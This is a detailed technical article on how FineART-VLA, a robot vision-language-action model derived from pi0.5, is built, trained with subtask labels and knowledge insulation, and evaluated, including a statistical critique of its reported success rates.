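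π0.5 already had two stages. Given "clean the bedroom", it would output a subtask such as "pick up the pillow" and then move. The version that other people can download does less. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the documentation for the LeRobot copy, explains that the copy only generates continuous movements, because Physical Intelligence did not release the subtask prediction.

Choghari and colleagues extended the LeRobot copy so that it could train on subtask labels, write a subtask before moving, and use knowledge insulation, which keeps one of the training signals from changing the backbone. Physical Intelligence had already described all three, so FineART-VLA's architecture is mostly a public reconstruction of an existing design, and the new part is its training data.

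### Parts and inputs

The largest part is the backbone, a version of Google's Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters, or weights. An image encoder called SigLIP converts each camera picture into vectors that Gemma can process alongside words. The action expert, which produces the movements, has 300 million parameters. Its small size saves time because it must run repeatedly for each chunk of movement, while the backbone can process the pictures once and keep the results.

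The model uses images from the overhead camera and the two wrist cameras. It doesn't use the robot's fourth camera, whose low angle gives the best view of contact with the table. The program shrinks each picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so an object 20 pixels wide in the published video is 7 pixels wide in the model's input. This could matter for thin cables and small sockets.

The model also receives 14 numbers for the positions of the joints and grippers. The program rounds each number to one of 256 levels and adds the result to the prompt as text. For a joint with a range of 180 degrees, one level would be about 0.7 degrees. The length of this text changes with almost every observation, so a compiled model would have to be recompiled nearly every time. Choghari and colleagues therefore run the model without compilation, which is a common way to speed up a network.

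All of these inputs describe the present moment. The model receives no earlier pictures and, according to Choghari and colleagues' description of the prompt, no list of completed subtasks. It has to work out its progress from the current scene, just as a policy without subtasks does. The subtask text helps only over short periods. Once the model has written "place the bread on the plate", it uses that text for several seconds, which keeps the next few chunks directed at the same step. Black and colleagues name the lack of memory as a weakness of π0.5, for example when a robot has to remember where it stored something.

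### One decision, step by step

Suppose the instruction is "prepare breakfast". The plate is on the tray, the bread is on the plate, and two donuts are still on the table. The backbone processes the three pictures and the instruction and outputs "pick up the pink donut" one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The model then processes the pictures again with the new subtask and the joint positions in the prompt. The action expert uses the result to produce an action chunk of 50 steps with 14 values each. At the recordings' rate of 30 frames per second, a chunk covers about 1.7 seconds. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk without using new camera images, and then the model produces another chunk from new pictures. The median subtask lasts 8.6 seconds, which would take about five full chunks.

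Choghari and colleagues summarize the model's outputs in one equation, which in simpler symbols is:

$$p(u, f, A \mid o, g) = p(u \mid o, g) \times p(f \mid o, u) \times p(A \mid z)$$

Here *o* stands for the current pictures and joint positions, *g* for the instruction and *u* for the subtask. *A* is the action chunk, and *f* is the same movement written as a sequence of tokens. The left side is the probability of a particular subtask and movement in a given situation, and the right side splits it into three factors:

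- **Choosing the subtask.** The first factor is the probability of each possible subtask text, given the observation and the whole task. In the breakfast example, picking up either donut would be a sensible next step, so both should receive a high probability.
- **Predicting the movement as tokens.** The second factor uses FAST, a method that compresses a movement into a short sequence of tokens, so that the backbone can learn to predict movements in the same way it predicts words.
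- **Predicting the movement as continuous values.** In the third factor, *z* is the backbone's internal representation of the observation and the subtask. The action expert turns it into joint and gripper commands.

The second factor matters only during training. Black and colleagues found that models learn faster from movement tokens, but generating them one after another is too slow to control a robot in real time. Physical Intelligence discards the tokens after training in its own version of the model, and FineART-VLA also relies on the action expert to control the robot.

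The instruction appears only in the first factor, so once the model has written a subtask, the movement depends on that text and no longer on the original request. If a user asks for the donut in the left bin and the model writes "put the donut in the bin", the action expert cannot recover the word "left". The risk of losing such details is a good reason to train on specific labels.

### Which parts can use which information

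Gemma and the action expert are both transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens and let each token draw on information from others. This is called attention. The developers decide which tokens can attend to which:

| Tokens | Can attend to | Cannot attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and text in the prompt | Each other | Anything the model is generating |
| Subtask being written | The prompt and earlier subtask tokens | Later subtask tokens |
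| FAST movement tokens (training only) | The prompt and earlier FAST tokens | Later FAST tokens, continuous movement |
| Continuous movement | The prompt and the whole chunk | FAST tokens |

During training, the program has the full text of the correct subtask. If a token could attend to later ones, the model could learn to copy them, which would be useless on the robot, where the later words do not exist yet. Similarly, the action expert cannot attend to the FAST tokens, which encode the same movement, because it could then decode the correct movement from them and learn little about the pictures.

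The action expert generates all 50 steps of the continuous movement together, so each step can attend to the others and the start of a reach can fit the grasp at its end. Since the prompt never attends to the output, the program can compute the backbone's results for the prompt once and reuse them while the action expert refines the movement.

The paper is not entirely consistent about the joint positions. Its main text groups them with the movement, while its appendix places them in the prompt as text. The equation includes them in the choice of subtask, but the attention diagram for that stage shows only the pictures and the instruction. Anyone rebuilding the model would need to check the code.

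### From noise to movement

The action expert generates a chunk by *flow matching*, a method also common in image generation. It starts with 700 random numbers and shifts them in several rounds until they form a usable movement.

During training, the program mixes a recorded movement *A* with random noise *ε*:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)A + \tau\epsilon$$

At *τ* = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 0 it is the recorded movement. The action expert receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference *ε* − *A*, which is the direction from the movement towards the noise. On the robot, it starts with noise and goes the other way, subtracting a fraction of the predicted difference in each round. (Black and colleagues number *τ* in the opposite direction.)

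If only one movement were possible, one round would be enough. Suppose the correct value for one joint is 0.3 and the random starting value is 1.5, a difference of 1.2. Four rounds that each subtract a quarter of the difference give 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a single round that subtracts all of it also gives 0.3.

Several rounds become necessary when there is more than one good answer. Take again the cup that half the operators reach around on the left, written as −1, and half on the right, written as +1. At 0 the gripper hits it. The following table shows what a perfectly trained network would do in four rounds if the random starting value were 0.40:

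| *τ* | Current value | Best guess of the final value | Predicted difference | New value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.00 | −2.60 | 1.00 |

In the first round the value is pure noise and doesn't indicate a direction, so the network's best prediction is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0. The network moves the value only a quarter of the way there, then predicts again. Because the value is still slightly positive, the right-hand route is now a little more likely, and it becomes more likely with each round until the value reaches +1. Starting from −0.40, the value would reach −1. With only four rounds, a value that starts very close to 0 can still end between the two routes, but this happens less often with more rounds.

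FineART-VLA does this for all 700 numbers at once, and the pictures and the subtask influence every guess. Black and colleagues use 10 rounds for π0.5. Choghari and colleagues do not say how many rounds FineART-VLA uses.

### Three ways to run the model

Choghari and colleagues describe three modes, which differ in the text that guides the movement.

In *flat* mode, the model writes no subtasks, and the action expert works from the original instruction throughout. This is the only suitable mode for the comparison models that Choghari and colleagues trained without subtask labels, since those models never learned to write subtasks. It is poorly suited to FineART-VLA, which was not trained to move from the instruction alone. The training software can teach this by hiding the subtask from some examples, but Choghari and colleagues left that option off in every run.

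In *hierarchical* mode, the normal way to run FineART-VLA, the model writes its own subtask, follows it for several chunks, and then writes another. Each time, it receives the original instruction and new pictures.

In *interactive* mode, a person supplies the subtasks and can type a new one while the robot is moving, without reloading the model. In the simpler setup, the program then discards any movements it had planned under the old subtask. With an option called real-time chunking, it instead blends those remaining movements into the new ones to avoid a sudden change of direction.

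The operator in interactive mode also decides when a step is finished. The robot achieved its 76% success rate on the breakfast task in this mode, so it had help with timing as well as planning.

### Planning on a timer

Hierarchical mode has no substitute for the operator's judgment of when a step is complete. The program requests a new subtask after a set interval, whether or not the robot has finished the last one. Users can change the interval, but Choghari and colleagues do not report which one they used in their trials.

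A fixed interval will often be wrong because subtasks vary in length. Suppose a robot needs 10.2 seconds to pick up a plate and 8.8 seconds to place it, and the interval is 10 seconds. At the first check, the robot is still lifting the plate, so the model may write "pick up the white plate" again. That text then applies until the 20-second mark, although the robot should have finished placing the plate at 19 seconds. During this time, the action expert receives an instruction to pick up a plate that is already in the gripper, a combination that the recordings contain only in the last moments of a step. The arm might hover, or it might put the plate down and grasp it again.

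A two-second interval would limit such a delay to two seconds, but it would give the model more chances to switch subtasks before finishing one. The bread and the donuts can go on the plate in any order, and the prompt does not include the previous choice, so the model may choose a donut when the arm is already halfway to the bread. Black and colleagues report a similar problem with π0.5, whose subtask prediction was "easily distracted". The robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Writing a subtask also takes time because the backbone runs once for each token.

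Frequent checks do help when something goes wrong. If the bread slips out of the gripper, the next set of pictures shows it on the table, and the model can write "pick up the bread" again without a separate error signal. But if the model fails to detect the drop and writes "place the bread on the plate", the arm may make the placing movement with an empty gripper.

A second model could detect when each step ends. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) added support for Robometer, a model that estimates from video and a written instruction how far a robot has progressed and whether it has succeeded. A developer could give Robometer the current subtask and prompt FineART-VLA for the next one when the score is high enough. But Robometer is built on a 4-billion-parameter network, so it would need more computing power than FineART-VLA, and the developer would have to test whether it is accurate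 on steps that last only a few seconds.

### One model or two?

Two earlier systems, SayCan (2022) and Hi Robot (2025), use one model (the planner) to choose the next step and another (the policy) to carry it out. This lets developers replace the planner without retraining the policy. The planner can also be much larger, because it has to run only once every few seconds.

A planner can produce a subtask that the policy cannot carry out, or describe it in words the policy has not learned. FineART-VLA learns to write subtasks and to follow them from the same labels, so the wording should match. Choghari and colleagues compare this approach to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer.

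Black and colleagues tested several planners with π0.5 on four household tasks. The model did best when it wrote its own subtasks, even better than when an expert wrote them. It did worst when GPT-4 wrote them, although GPT-4 had a description of the task and a list of common subtask labels to choose from. But GPT-4 had not been trained on robot data, and much stronger general models are now available. The test therefore supports training the planner on robot data, but it does not show whether the planner and the policy need to be the same network.

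The second-best option in that test was a model that had trained on subtask labels but wrote no subtasks while the robot was running. This suggests that much of the labels' benefit comes from what the network learns from them during training.

For about 11% of their planning examples from wheeled robots, experts had directed a trained π0.5 robot by giving it one subtask after another. The planner was significantly worse without these examples. FineART lacks such examples. Its labels describe what skilled human operators did, so they don't show which commands the trained policy can carry out.

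A separate planner, such as a larger model, could also do the planning and leave only the movement to FineART-VLA, because other software can change the subtask through the same controls that a person uses in interactive mode.

### Is it LeRobot's first System 1-System 2 model?

The terms System 1 and System 2 come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. In the announcement, Choghari and colleagues use System 2 for the part that predicts subtasks and System 1 for the part that turns them into actions. They call FineART-VLA "LeRobot's first open System 1-System 2 VLA" and, elsewhere, the first such model in LeRobot "that can reason over step-by-step actions".

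The first version of the claim is hard to defend without a definition of "dual system". NVIDIA has used the term for its open GR00T models since 2025, with a vision-language model as System 2 and a movement generator as System 1. Hugging Face replaced GR00T N1.5 with N1.7 in LeRobot in July 2026, more than three months before the announcement. By NVIDIA's definition, the LeRobot copy of π0.5 would also qualify, since it has a backbone and an action expert.

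FineART-VLA writes a subtask as a sentence before it generates movements, and a person can read, check and replace that sentence. In GR00T N1.7, the vision-language model passes its internal representation directly to the part that generates movements. Because GR00T does not predict subtasks, it has no System 2 by Scale AI's definition.

The claim is probably right under that narrower definition. In the July release, Hugging Face still described policies that learn from timestamped subtasks as future work, and its documentation for π0.5 lists subtask prediction among the missing features. The word "reason" is less helpful, because LeRobot had also added MolmoAct2 in July, and the paper introducing MolmoAct2 calls it an action reasoning model.

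There has been at least one small public attempt outside LeRobot to restore π0.5's missing ability. *pi0.5 subtask fine-tune*, a model page on Hugging Face, describes 100 training steps on 30 simulated episodes, using Physical Intelligence's own software. FineART-VLA was trained for 300,000 steps on recordings from a real robot. The claim would be more exact if it said that FineART-VLA is the first model in LeRobot to write its next subtask in words and then act on it.

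## How was FineART-VLA trained?

Choghari and colleagues trained FineART-VLA for about a week on eight GPUs, starting from LeRobot's copy of π0.5. Training simultaneously reduced errors in the continuous movement, a tokenized version of that movement, and the wording of the next subtask. For comparison, they also trained models without subtask training, without knowledge insulation, and without either.

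### The three-part loss

A *loss* is a number that measures how far a network's output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Choghari and colleagues add up three losses:

$$L = 10\,L_{\text{flow}} + L_{\text{FAST}} + \lambda L_{\text{text}}$$

The factor *λ* is 1 for models with subtask training and 0 for models without it.

The text loss teaches the backbone to write the next subtask. For each token in the annotator's label, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. If the next token is "bread" and the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11.

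The FAST loss works the same way, except that the correct tokens encode the recorded movement. To predict them, the backbone has to extract visual details that matter for movement, such as the exact position of a plate's rim.

The flow loss is the squared error in the action expert's prediction of *ε* − *A*, the random noise minus the recorded movement. If that difference is 1.2 for one joint and the expert predicts 1.0, the loss for that joint is 0.04. By default, the training code reuses each set of pictures for five random draws of noise, so the expert gets five training examples from each run of the much larger backbone.

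The weight of 10 comes from π0.5. Black and colleagues trained that model for 280,000 steps on tokens alone, then added a randomly initialized action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps with the flow loss multiplied by 10. Squared errors and logarithms of probabilities are on different scales, so this weight doesn't make movement ten times as important as language.

### How FAST turns movement into tokens

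Earlier models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA used one token for every value, which would take 700 tokens for a FineART action chunk. Consecutive values also barely differ. *TokenPB* (2026) points out that a model can therefore often get a low loss by repeating the last movement token, and then it learns little else.

*FAST* (2025) introduced a more compact encoding, which has four steps:

1. Scale the values of each joint so that nearly all of them lie between −1 and 1.
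2. Describe each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image files also use.
3. Round the strength of each wave to a whole number. Most of the fast waves in a smooth movement round to zero.
4. Replace common sequences of these numbers with single tokens, using byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to split text into tokens.

Suppose one joint has the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 over four steps. The transform turns them into the strengths 0.50, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02. Multiplying by 10 and rounding gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. Dividing by 10 and reversing the transform gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, which is close to the original movement even though only two of the four rounded numbers are nonzero.

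FAST's waves are fixed in advance. Newer methods, several of which *ActionPiece* (2026) describes, learn the encoding itself from robot data.

### Two kinds of training sample

With subtask training, 30% of the samples (about 19 in a batch of 64) train the backbone to write subtasks, and the other 70% train movement.

Thirty seconds into the invented breakfast episode, the operator is placing the bread. This moment can serve as either a subtask sample or a movement sample. The subtask sample contains the pictures and the instruction "prepare breakfast", and the correct output is "place the bread on the left side of the plate". The movement sample contains the pictures, the joint positions and the subtask text, and the correct output is the next 50 steps of movement. The program can't use the same prompt for both, because including the subtask text would give away the answer to the subtask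 sample.

According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, the program computes all the losses on every action chunk, which seems to contradict this split. But the main text and two figure captions describe the 30/70 split, so that sentence probably refers only to the two movement losses.

On average, about 13% of frames are close enough to the end of a subtask that the 1.7-second chunk of movement starting there runs into the next subtask. Choghari and colleagues don't mention cutting these chunks short. If they left them whole, the model also learned to begin the next subtask while its prompt still contained the old one. That could help the robot move smoothly between subtasks, but it could also make the robot start a subtask that nobody has requested yet.

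### How knowledge insulation works

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced knowledge insulation to address a problem with attaching a new action expert to a pretrained backbone. The backbone already connects pictures with words, but the expert starts with random weights, so its first predictions are useless. Ordinary training adjusts both networks in response to the expert's errors.

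To make these corrections, the program calculates a *gradient* for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Since the expert uses the backbone's output, the gradient of the flow loss passes back through the expert into the backbone. While the expert's weights are still random, this gradient can change the backbone's weights in ways that have little to do with the task.

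An example with two weights shows the effect. The backbone multiplies an input of 1 by *b* = 2. The expert multiplies the result by *a*, which has a random starting value of −0.5. The predicted movement is therefore −1. The correct movement is 1, so the squared error is 4. Suppose also that *b* = 2 is exactly right for predicting words, so the token loss is (*b* − 2)², or zero. The gradients of the movement loss are:

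$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2(ab-1)b = -8 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2(ab-1)a = 2$$

With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.8. Without insulation, *b* also falls by 0.2:

| | Before the step | After, without insulation | After, with insulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert weight *a* | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Backbone weight *b* | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Predicted movement | −1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
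| Movement loss | 4 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Token loss | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The backbone's weight was already correct and changed only because *a* happened to start below zero. Now that *a* is positive, the gradient pushes *b* back up. A real backbone has 2 billion weights, and many changes like this can damage what it learned in pretraining. With insulation, only the expert changes, and after two more steps the predicted movement is 0.98.

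Insulation works through an operation called a *stop-gradient*, written sg:

$$\text{sg}(x) = x \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

The operation passes a number on unchanged, but the program treats that number as a constant when it calculates gradients. In the example, the expert multiplies *a* by sg(*b*) instead of *b*. The forward pass (the calculation from inputs to outputs) is the same, so the predicted movement before the step is still −1. The only change is that the step no longer corrects *b*.

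At every layer of FineART-VLA, the expert uses attention to draw on the backbone's *keys*, which determine how much attention each token gets, and its *values*, which contain the information to pass on. Choghari and colleagues apply the stop-gradient to both. Because a stop-gradient only affects training, insulation changes the finished model's weights but not the computation it runs on the robot.

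The backbone still learns from the other two losses. If predicting the right words required *b* = 2.2 in the example, the token loss would move *b* from 2 to 2.04 in the first step, with or without insulation. In the full model, the losses change these parts:

| Loss | Backbone, without insulation | Backbone, with insulation | Action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Yes | No | Yes |
| FAST | Yes | Yes | No |
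| Text | Yes | Yes | No |

The FAST loss is essential here because it trains the backbone to predict movements itself. Driess and colleagues argue that a stop-gradient makes sense only if the backbone learns to do this. Otherwise, little in its training would lead it to represent the details that the expert needs.

Insulation also changes the effect of the weight of 10. With insulation, the flow loss trains only the expert's weights, so its weight can be 1, according to Driess and colleagues. Without insulation, the weight determines how much movement errors affect the backbone's training relative to token errors. Choghari and colleagues used 10 for every model, so their models without insulation might have done better with a smaller weight.

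### The evidence for knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues tested the technique mainly on real robots, with 10 trials per task for each model. In one task, an arm had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar setting, put objects inside and close it. The insulated model did best. A version without the stop-gradient had trouble following instructions, and so did π0, Physical Intelligence's earlier model, which learned only from the flow loss. In another task, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. Freezing the backbone completely would also protect its knowledge, but the frozen model scored 0%, because general training on pictures and text had not prepared the backbone to control a robot.

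The stop-gradient helped less in some other tests. When Driess and colleagues trained a model for a single type of robot to clear a table, the version without a stop-gradient also performed well. Training on captioned pictures and questions about images also preserved language skills, and with enough of this data a model could follow instructions well even without insulation. On DROID tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for a version of π0 that used FAST tokens. Each score had a margin of 0.09, so the differences could be due to chance.

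Most of the roughly 7.5-fold training speed-up that Choghari and colleagues attribute to insulation probably came from FAST tokens. The figure comes from the table-clearing task, where π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the full recipe to reach similar performance. Besides insulation, the full recipe added FAST tokens and general picture-and-text data, and it trained about as quickly as the version of π0 that used FAST tokens and had no action expert. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with one token per value, the result was worse than with FAST but still better than training on continuous movement alone.

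All of Choghari and colleagues' models, including those without insulation, learned from FAST tokens, so they should all have had most of this speed advantage. Training on both forms of movement does require about 20% more computation per step, according to Driess and colleagues.

There are two other reasons to expect a different effect in FineART-VLA. First, its action expert was probably not new, and an expert that can already control robots should do less damage than a randomly initialized one. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the page for the starting model, describes a working flow-matching component, and Choghari and colleagues don't mention replacing it. Second, π0.5 itself was trained with knowledge insulation, according to a copy of Physical Intelligence's documentation hosted by AlphaNeural.

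The other difference is that Choghari and colleagues list only FineART as data in their training settings, with no captioned pictures or general questions. Insulation stops the flow loss from changing the backbone, but the FAST and text losses still change it, and every picture used for those losses shows the same kind of robot at a table. The model could therefore lose some of its general knowledge even with insulation on.

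### Balancing large and small tasks

To keep FineART's largest tasks from dominating the training, Choghari and colleagues use a method from π0.5, which first draws a task and then a frame from that task. The probability of drawing task *i* is

$$p(i) = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

where *nᵢ* is the number of frames in the task, not counting idle ones, and the sum covers all 151 tasks. The exponent *α* determines how much size matters. Choghari and colleagues set it to 0.5, which means taking the square root of the number of frames.

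Suppose there were only two tasks, and one had 100 times as many frames as the other:

| Exponent *α* | Share of samples from the small task | Share from the large task | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 1 to 100 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the program draws from the large task ten times as often as from the small one. Because the large task has 100 times as many frames, each frame in the small task is ten times as likely to be drawn as a frame in the large one. The model gets more practice on rare skills this way, but it also sees the same few recordings more often and could memorize them. Choghari and colleagues used 0.5 in every run, so they have no evidence on whether another value would work better.

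Because of this balancing, the mix of work in training differs from the mix in the dataset. For example, the long tail's share of training samples depends on how many separate tasks it contains and how large each one is.

### A week on eight GPUs

Each model trained for 300,000 steps with 64 samples per step, or 19.2 million samples. FineART has 185.5 million frames, so this is about 10% of one full pass over the data (an *epoch*). A run took about a week on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or roughly 1,340 GPU-hours. That would cost about $4,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Choghari and colleagues ran the four combinations of subtask training and insulation at the same time on separate machines.

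The size of each adjustment depends on the learning rate, which rose to 0.000025 during the first 2,000 steps and then gradually fell to 0.000005. The backbone and the action expert had the same learning rate, so insulation was the only special protection for the backbone's weights.

Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a tenth of an epoch is more training than it sounds. The model trained on an average of about 474 samples per episode, or 36 per subtask. With subtask training, about 11 of those 36 train the model to write the subtask and 25 train it to predict the movement. Each movement sample covers 50 steps, so the 13.4 million movement samples contain about 672 million steps, or 3.6 times the number of frames in FineART. On average, the model was therefore trained on each recorded movement several times, although it processed only a small share of the frames.

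Training sampled a smaller share of frames from the largest tasks. It might have sampled only about 2% of the frames in a task with 10,000 episodes of average length, compared with 17% or more in a task with 100 such episodes. These are rough estimates because the exact shares depend on the sizes of all the other tasks.

Choghari and colleagues expect longer training to show a larger benefit from subtask labels, which is plausible because the model has so many different descriptions to learn. But longer training could also help the models without subtask labels catch up, or make the backbone lose more of its general knowledge. The team saved 120 copies of the model during training, one every 2,500 steps. Testing a few of them on the robot would show whether performance was still rising at the end, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

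A short run also favours recipes that learn quickly. If one model is ahead after 300,000 steps, it may have learned something the other never would, or it may just have learned it sooner. The paper reports only one run for each recipe, so it can't show how much the results would vary if a recipe were rerun with different random samples.

The run is also only weak evidence that a policy needs a dataset as large as FineART, because Choghari and colleagues did not train a model on a smaller random subset, such as 400 hours, for the same number of steps. That model would see each frame more often and might do nearly as well.

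### What changes without subtask training

For the models without subtask training, Choghari and colleagues set *λ* to 0, which removes the text loss, and also replace the subtask text in the movement samples with the instruction for the whole task. For the breakfast frame, these models learn to connect the placing movement with "prepare breakfast" instead of "place the bread on the left side of the plate".

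The number of movement samples changes as well. Without subtask samples, the whole batch teaches movement, so these models get about 43% more practice at it in the same number of steps:

| | With subtask training | Without subtask training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the text loss | 1 | 0 |
| Samples that teach subtask prediction | 5.8 million | 0 |
| Samples that teach movement | 13.4 million | 19.2 million |
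| Text in the movement samples | Current subtask | Whole-task instruction |

The extra practice should help the models without subtask training, particularly on simple tasks where the instruction describes the whole movement. The change in text could hurt their performance when a person gives them steps one at a time, because they never trained on FineART's movements with that kind of instruction.

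Two more models would help separate the effects. One would learn movements from subtask text but never learn to write subtasks, which would show how much the specific descriptions help on their own. The other would learn to write subtasks but learn movements from the whole-task instruction, which would show whether predicting the next step improves the backbone even when the robot doesn't use the prediction. Black and colleagues' comparison of planners for π0.5 suggests that it might. Choghari and colleagues trained neither model, so their comparison measures the effect of the whole recipe.

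## Do step-by-step labels improve results on the original robot?

On the type of robot that recorded FineART, a model trained with both subtask labels and knowledge insulation completed 28.0% of its rollouts, compared with 17.3% for a model trained with neither. Insulation seems to explain more of that gain than the labels do, because adding subtask training to a model that already used insulation raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The labels clearly helped one model fold a towel, but they may have hurt performance on some simpler tasks.

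### Six tasks and 25 starting positions

Choghari and colleagues chose six tasks in three grades of familiarity:

- **Familiar (in-distribution):** putting a cup on a shelf and folding a towel. FineART contains these tasks, with the same subtask wording.
- **Partly familiar:** putting a flower in a vase and a tool in a pegboard holder. FineART contains similar insertion movements, but with different instructions.
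- **Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution):** putting a cup on a saucer and sorting two tools into bins by type. FineART has no saucers and no sorting of tools by type.

The last two are not completely new to the model, since FineART includes cups, tools and more than 750 hours of sorting and organizing.

For each task, every model started from the same 25 arrangements of the objects. Models with subtask training generated their own subtasks as they worked, while the others followed the instruction for the whole task. The comparison therefore reflects both what a model learned from the labels and how well it used them to plan.

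Towel folding, for example, is scored in eight stages worth 12.5% each. For each of two folds, the robot has to approach an edge, grasp it, move it towards the opposite edge and lay it down there. A rollout with one finished fold scores 50% for progress, but only a rollout with both folds counts as a success.

The progress rate is useful when few rollouts succeed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) recommends measures more detailed than success or failure because they can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. But the progress rate can seem too high for a failed rollout. A robot that carries a tool to the pegboard but never inserts it scores 75%, because approaching the tool counts as much as inserting it.

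### Where the 3,400 rollouts went

Scale AI's announcement has a section headed "3,400 Real-World Evaluations". Fewer than a quarter of these rollouts belong to the six-task test on the original robot:

| Trials | Models tested | Rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six tasks on the original robot | 5 | 750 |
| Donut and breakfast tests on the original robot | 2 of the same 5 | 150 |
| Five of the six tasks on the second robot, YAM | 18 | 2,250 |
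| Other tasks on YAM | 8 of the same 18 | 250 |
| **Total** | **23** | **3,400** |

Choghari and colleagues tested five models on the original robot, all trained on FineART. Four cover the combinations of subtask training and insulation, and the fifth was trained without the long tail. The team did not test the unmodified π0.5 on this robot, so the 750 rollouts are useful for comparing ways of using FineART, but not for measuring how much the dataset itself improved π0.5 here.

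### The two-by-two test

Each overall figure below is an average of 150 rollouts, and each figure for a grade of familiarity is an average of 50.

| Training recipe | Familiar | Partly familiar | Unfamiliar | Overall success | Overall progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subtask training and insulation | 52% | 8% | 24% | 28.0% | 72.6% |
| Insulation only | 56% | 12% | 10% | 26.0% | 67.1% |
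| Subtask training only | 54% | 8% | 12% | 24.7% | 67.6% |
| Neither | 38% | 6% | 8% | 17.3% | 59.1% |

Choghari and colleagues conclude that the two methods help most on unfamiliar tasks and that both are needed to preserve the model's general knowledge. The first conclusion is true only by a small margin, since using both methods instead of neither raised success by 16 points on unfamiliar tasks and 14 points on familiar ones.

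The gain on unfamiliar tasks is also uncertain, because it comes from 12 successes against 4. If the two recipes were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The result also depends heavily on which tasks the team chose, because only two were unfamiliar.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

A success rate from a limited number of rollouts is an estimate. Its *standard error* is the typical distance between that estimate and the rate that an unlimited number of rollouts would give. If *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of independent rollouts, then

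$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a success rate of 28%, the standard error is about 9 points with 25 rollouts and 3.7 points with 150. As a rule of thumb, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. A model that scores 28% on one task with 25 rollouts could therefore have a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 46%.

Choghari and colleagues give similar figures, about 9 points for one task and 3 to 4 for an overall average, and advise readers to look for large, consistent effects. Many robotics papers report less detail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 reported the number of trials.

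The formula fails when a model never succeeds, because it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its small samples, avoids this problem. With no successes in 10 trials, the 95% interval is 0% to 28%. With none in 25, as every model scored on the pegboard, it is 0% to 13%.

The difference between two models' rates is less certain than either rate, because both rates contain error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If each rate has a standard error of 3.6 points, the difference has a standard error of 5.1 points.

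That calculation is slightly too pessimistic for the overall averages. It treats the 150 rollouts as one random pool, although every model had exactly 25 rollouts on each task, so the difference between an easy task and a hard one isn't a matter of luck. Calculating the error for each task first gives the following results:

| Change in recipe | Change in overall success (points) | Standard error (points) | Change ÷ standard error |
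|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both methods instead of neither | +10.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Adding insulation, without subtask training | +8.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Adding subtask training, without insulation | +7.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Adding insulation, with subtask training | +3.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Adding subtask training, with insulation | +2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Only the first two changes are more than twice their standard error. The change from subtask training without insulation comes close. With insulation, subtask training adds 2 points, or three more successes in 150 rollouts (42 instead of 39).

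Subtask training added 4.7 points on average across models with and without insulation, and insulation added 6.0, each with a standard error of 2.8. The labels may well help overall, but this test is too small to establish that.

Settling the question would take a much larger test. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent trials per policy. The same kind of calculation gives about 7,700 rollouts per recipe to distinguish 26% from 28%. For conclusions about single tasks, *RoboLab* (2026), which introduces a simulated test for robot policies, recommends at least 100 trials per task, four times as many as Choghari and colleagues ran.

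### One training run per recipe

These standard errors cover luck during the rollouts but not luck during training, and Choghari and colleagues trained each recipe only once.

Other experiments suggest that this kind of luck varies greatly between methods. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to put a ball in a basket and ran 1,340 rollouts on a low-cost arm. Two sets of π0.5 models with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training) succeeded in 65% (98 of 150) and 64% (32 of 50) of rollouts. But with Diffusion Policy, a smaller type of model, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 rollouts and another in 0 of 10, then 0 again in a repeat test.

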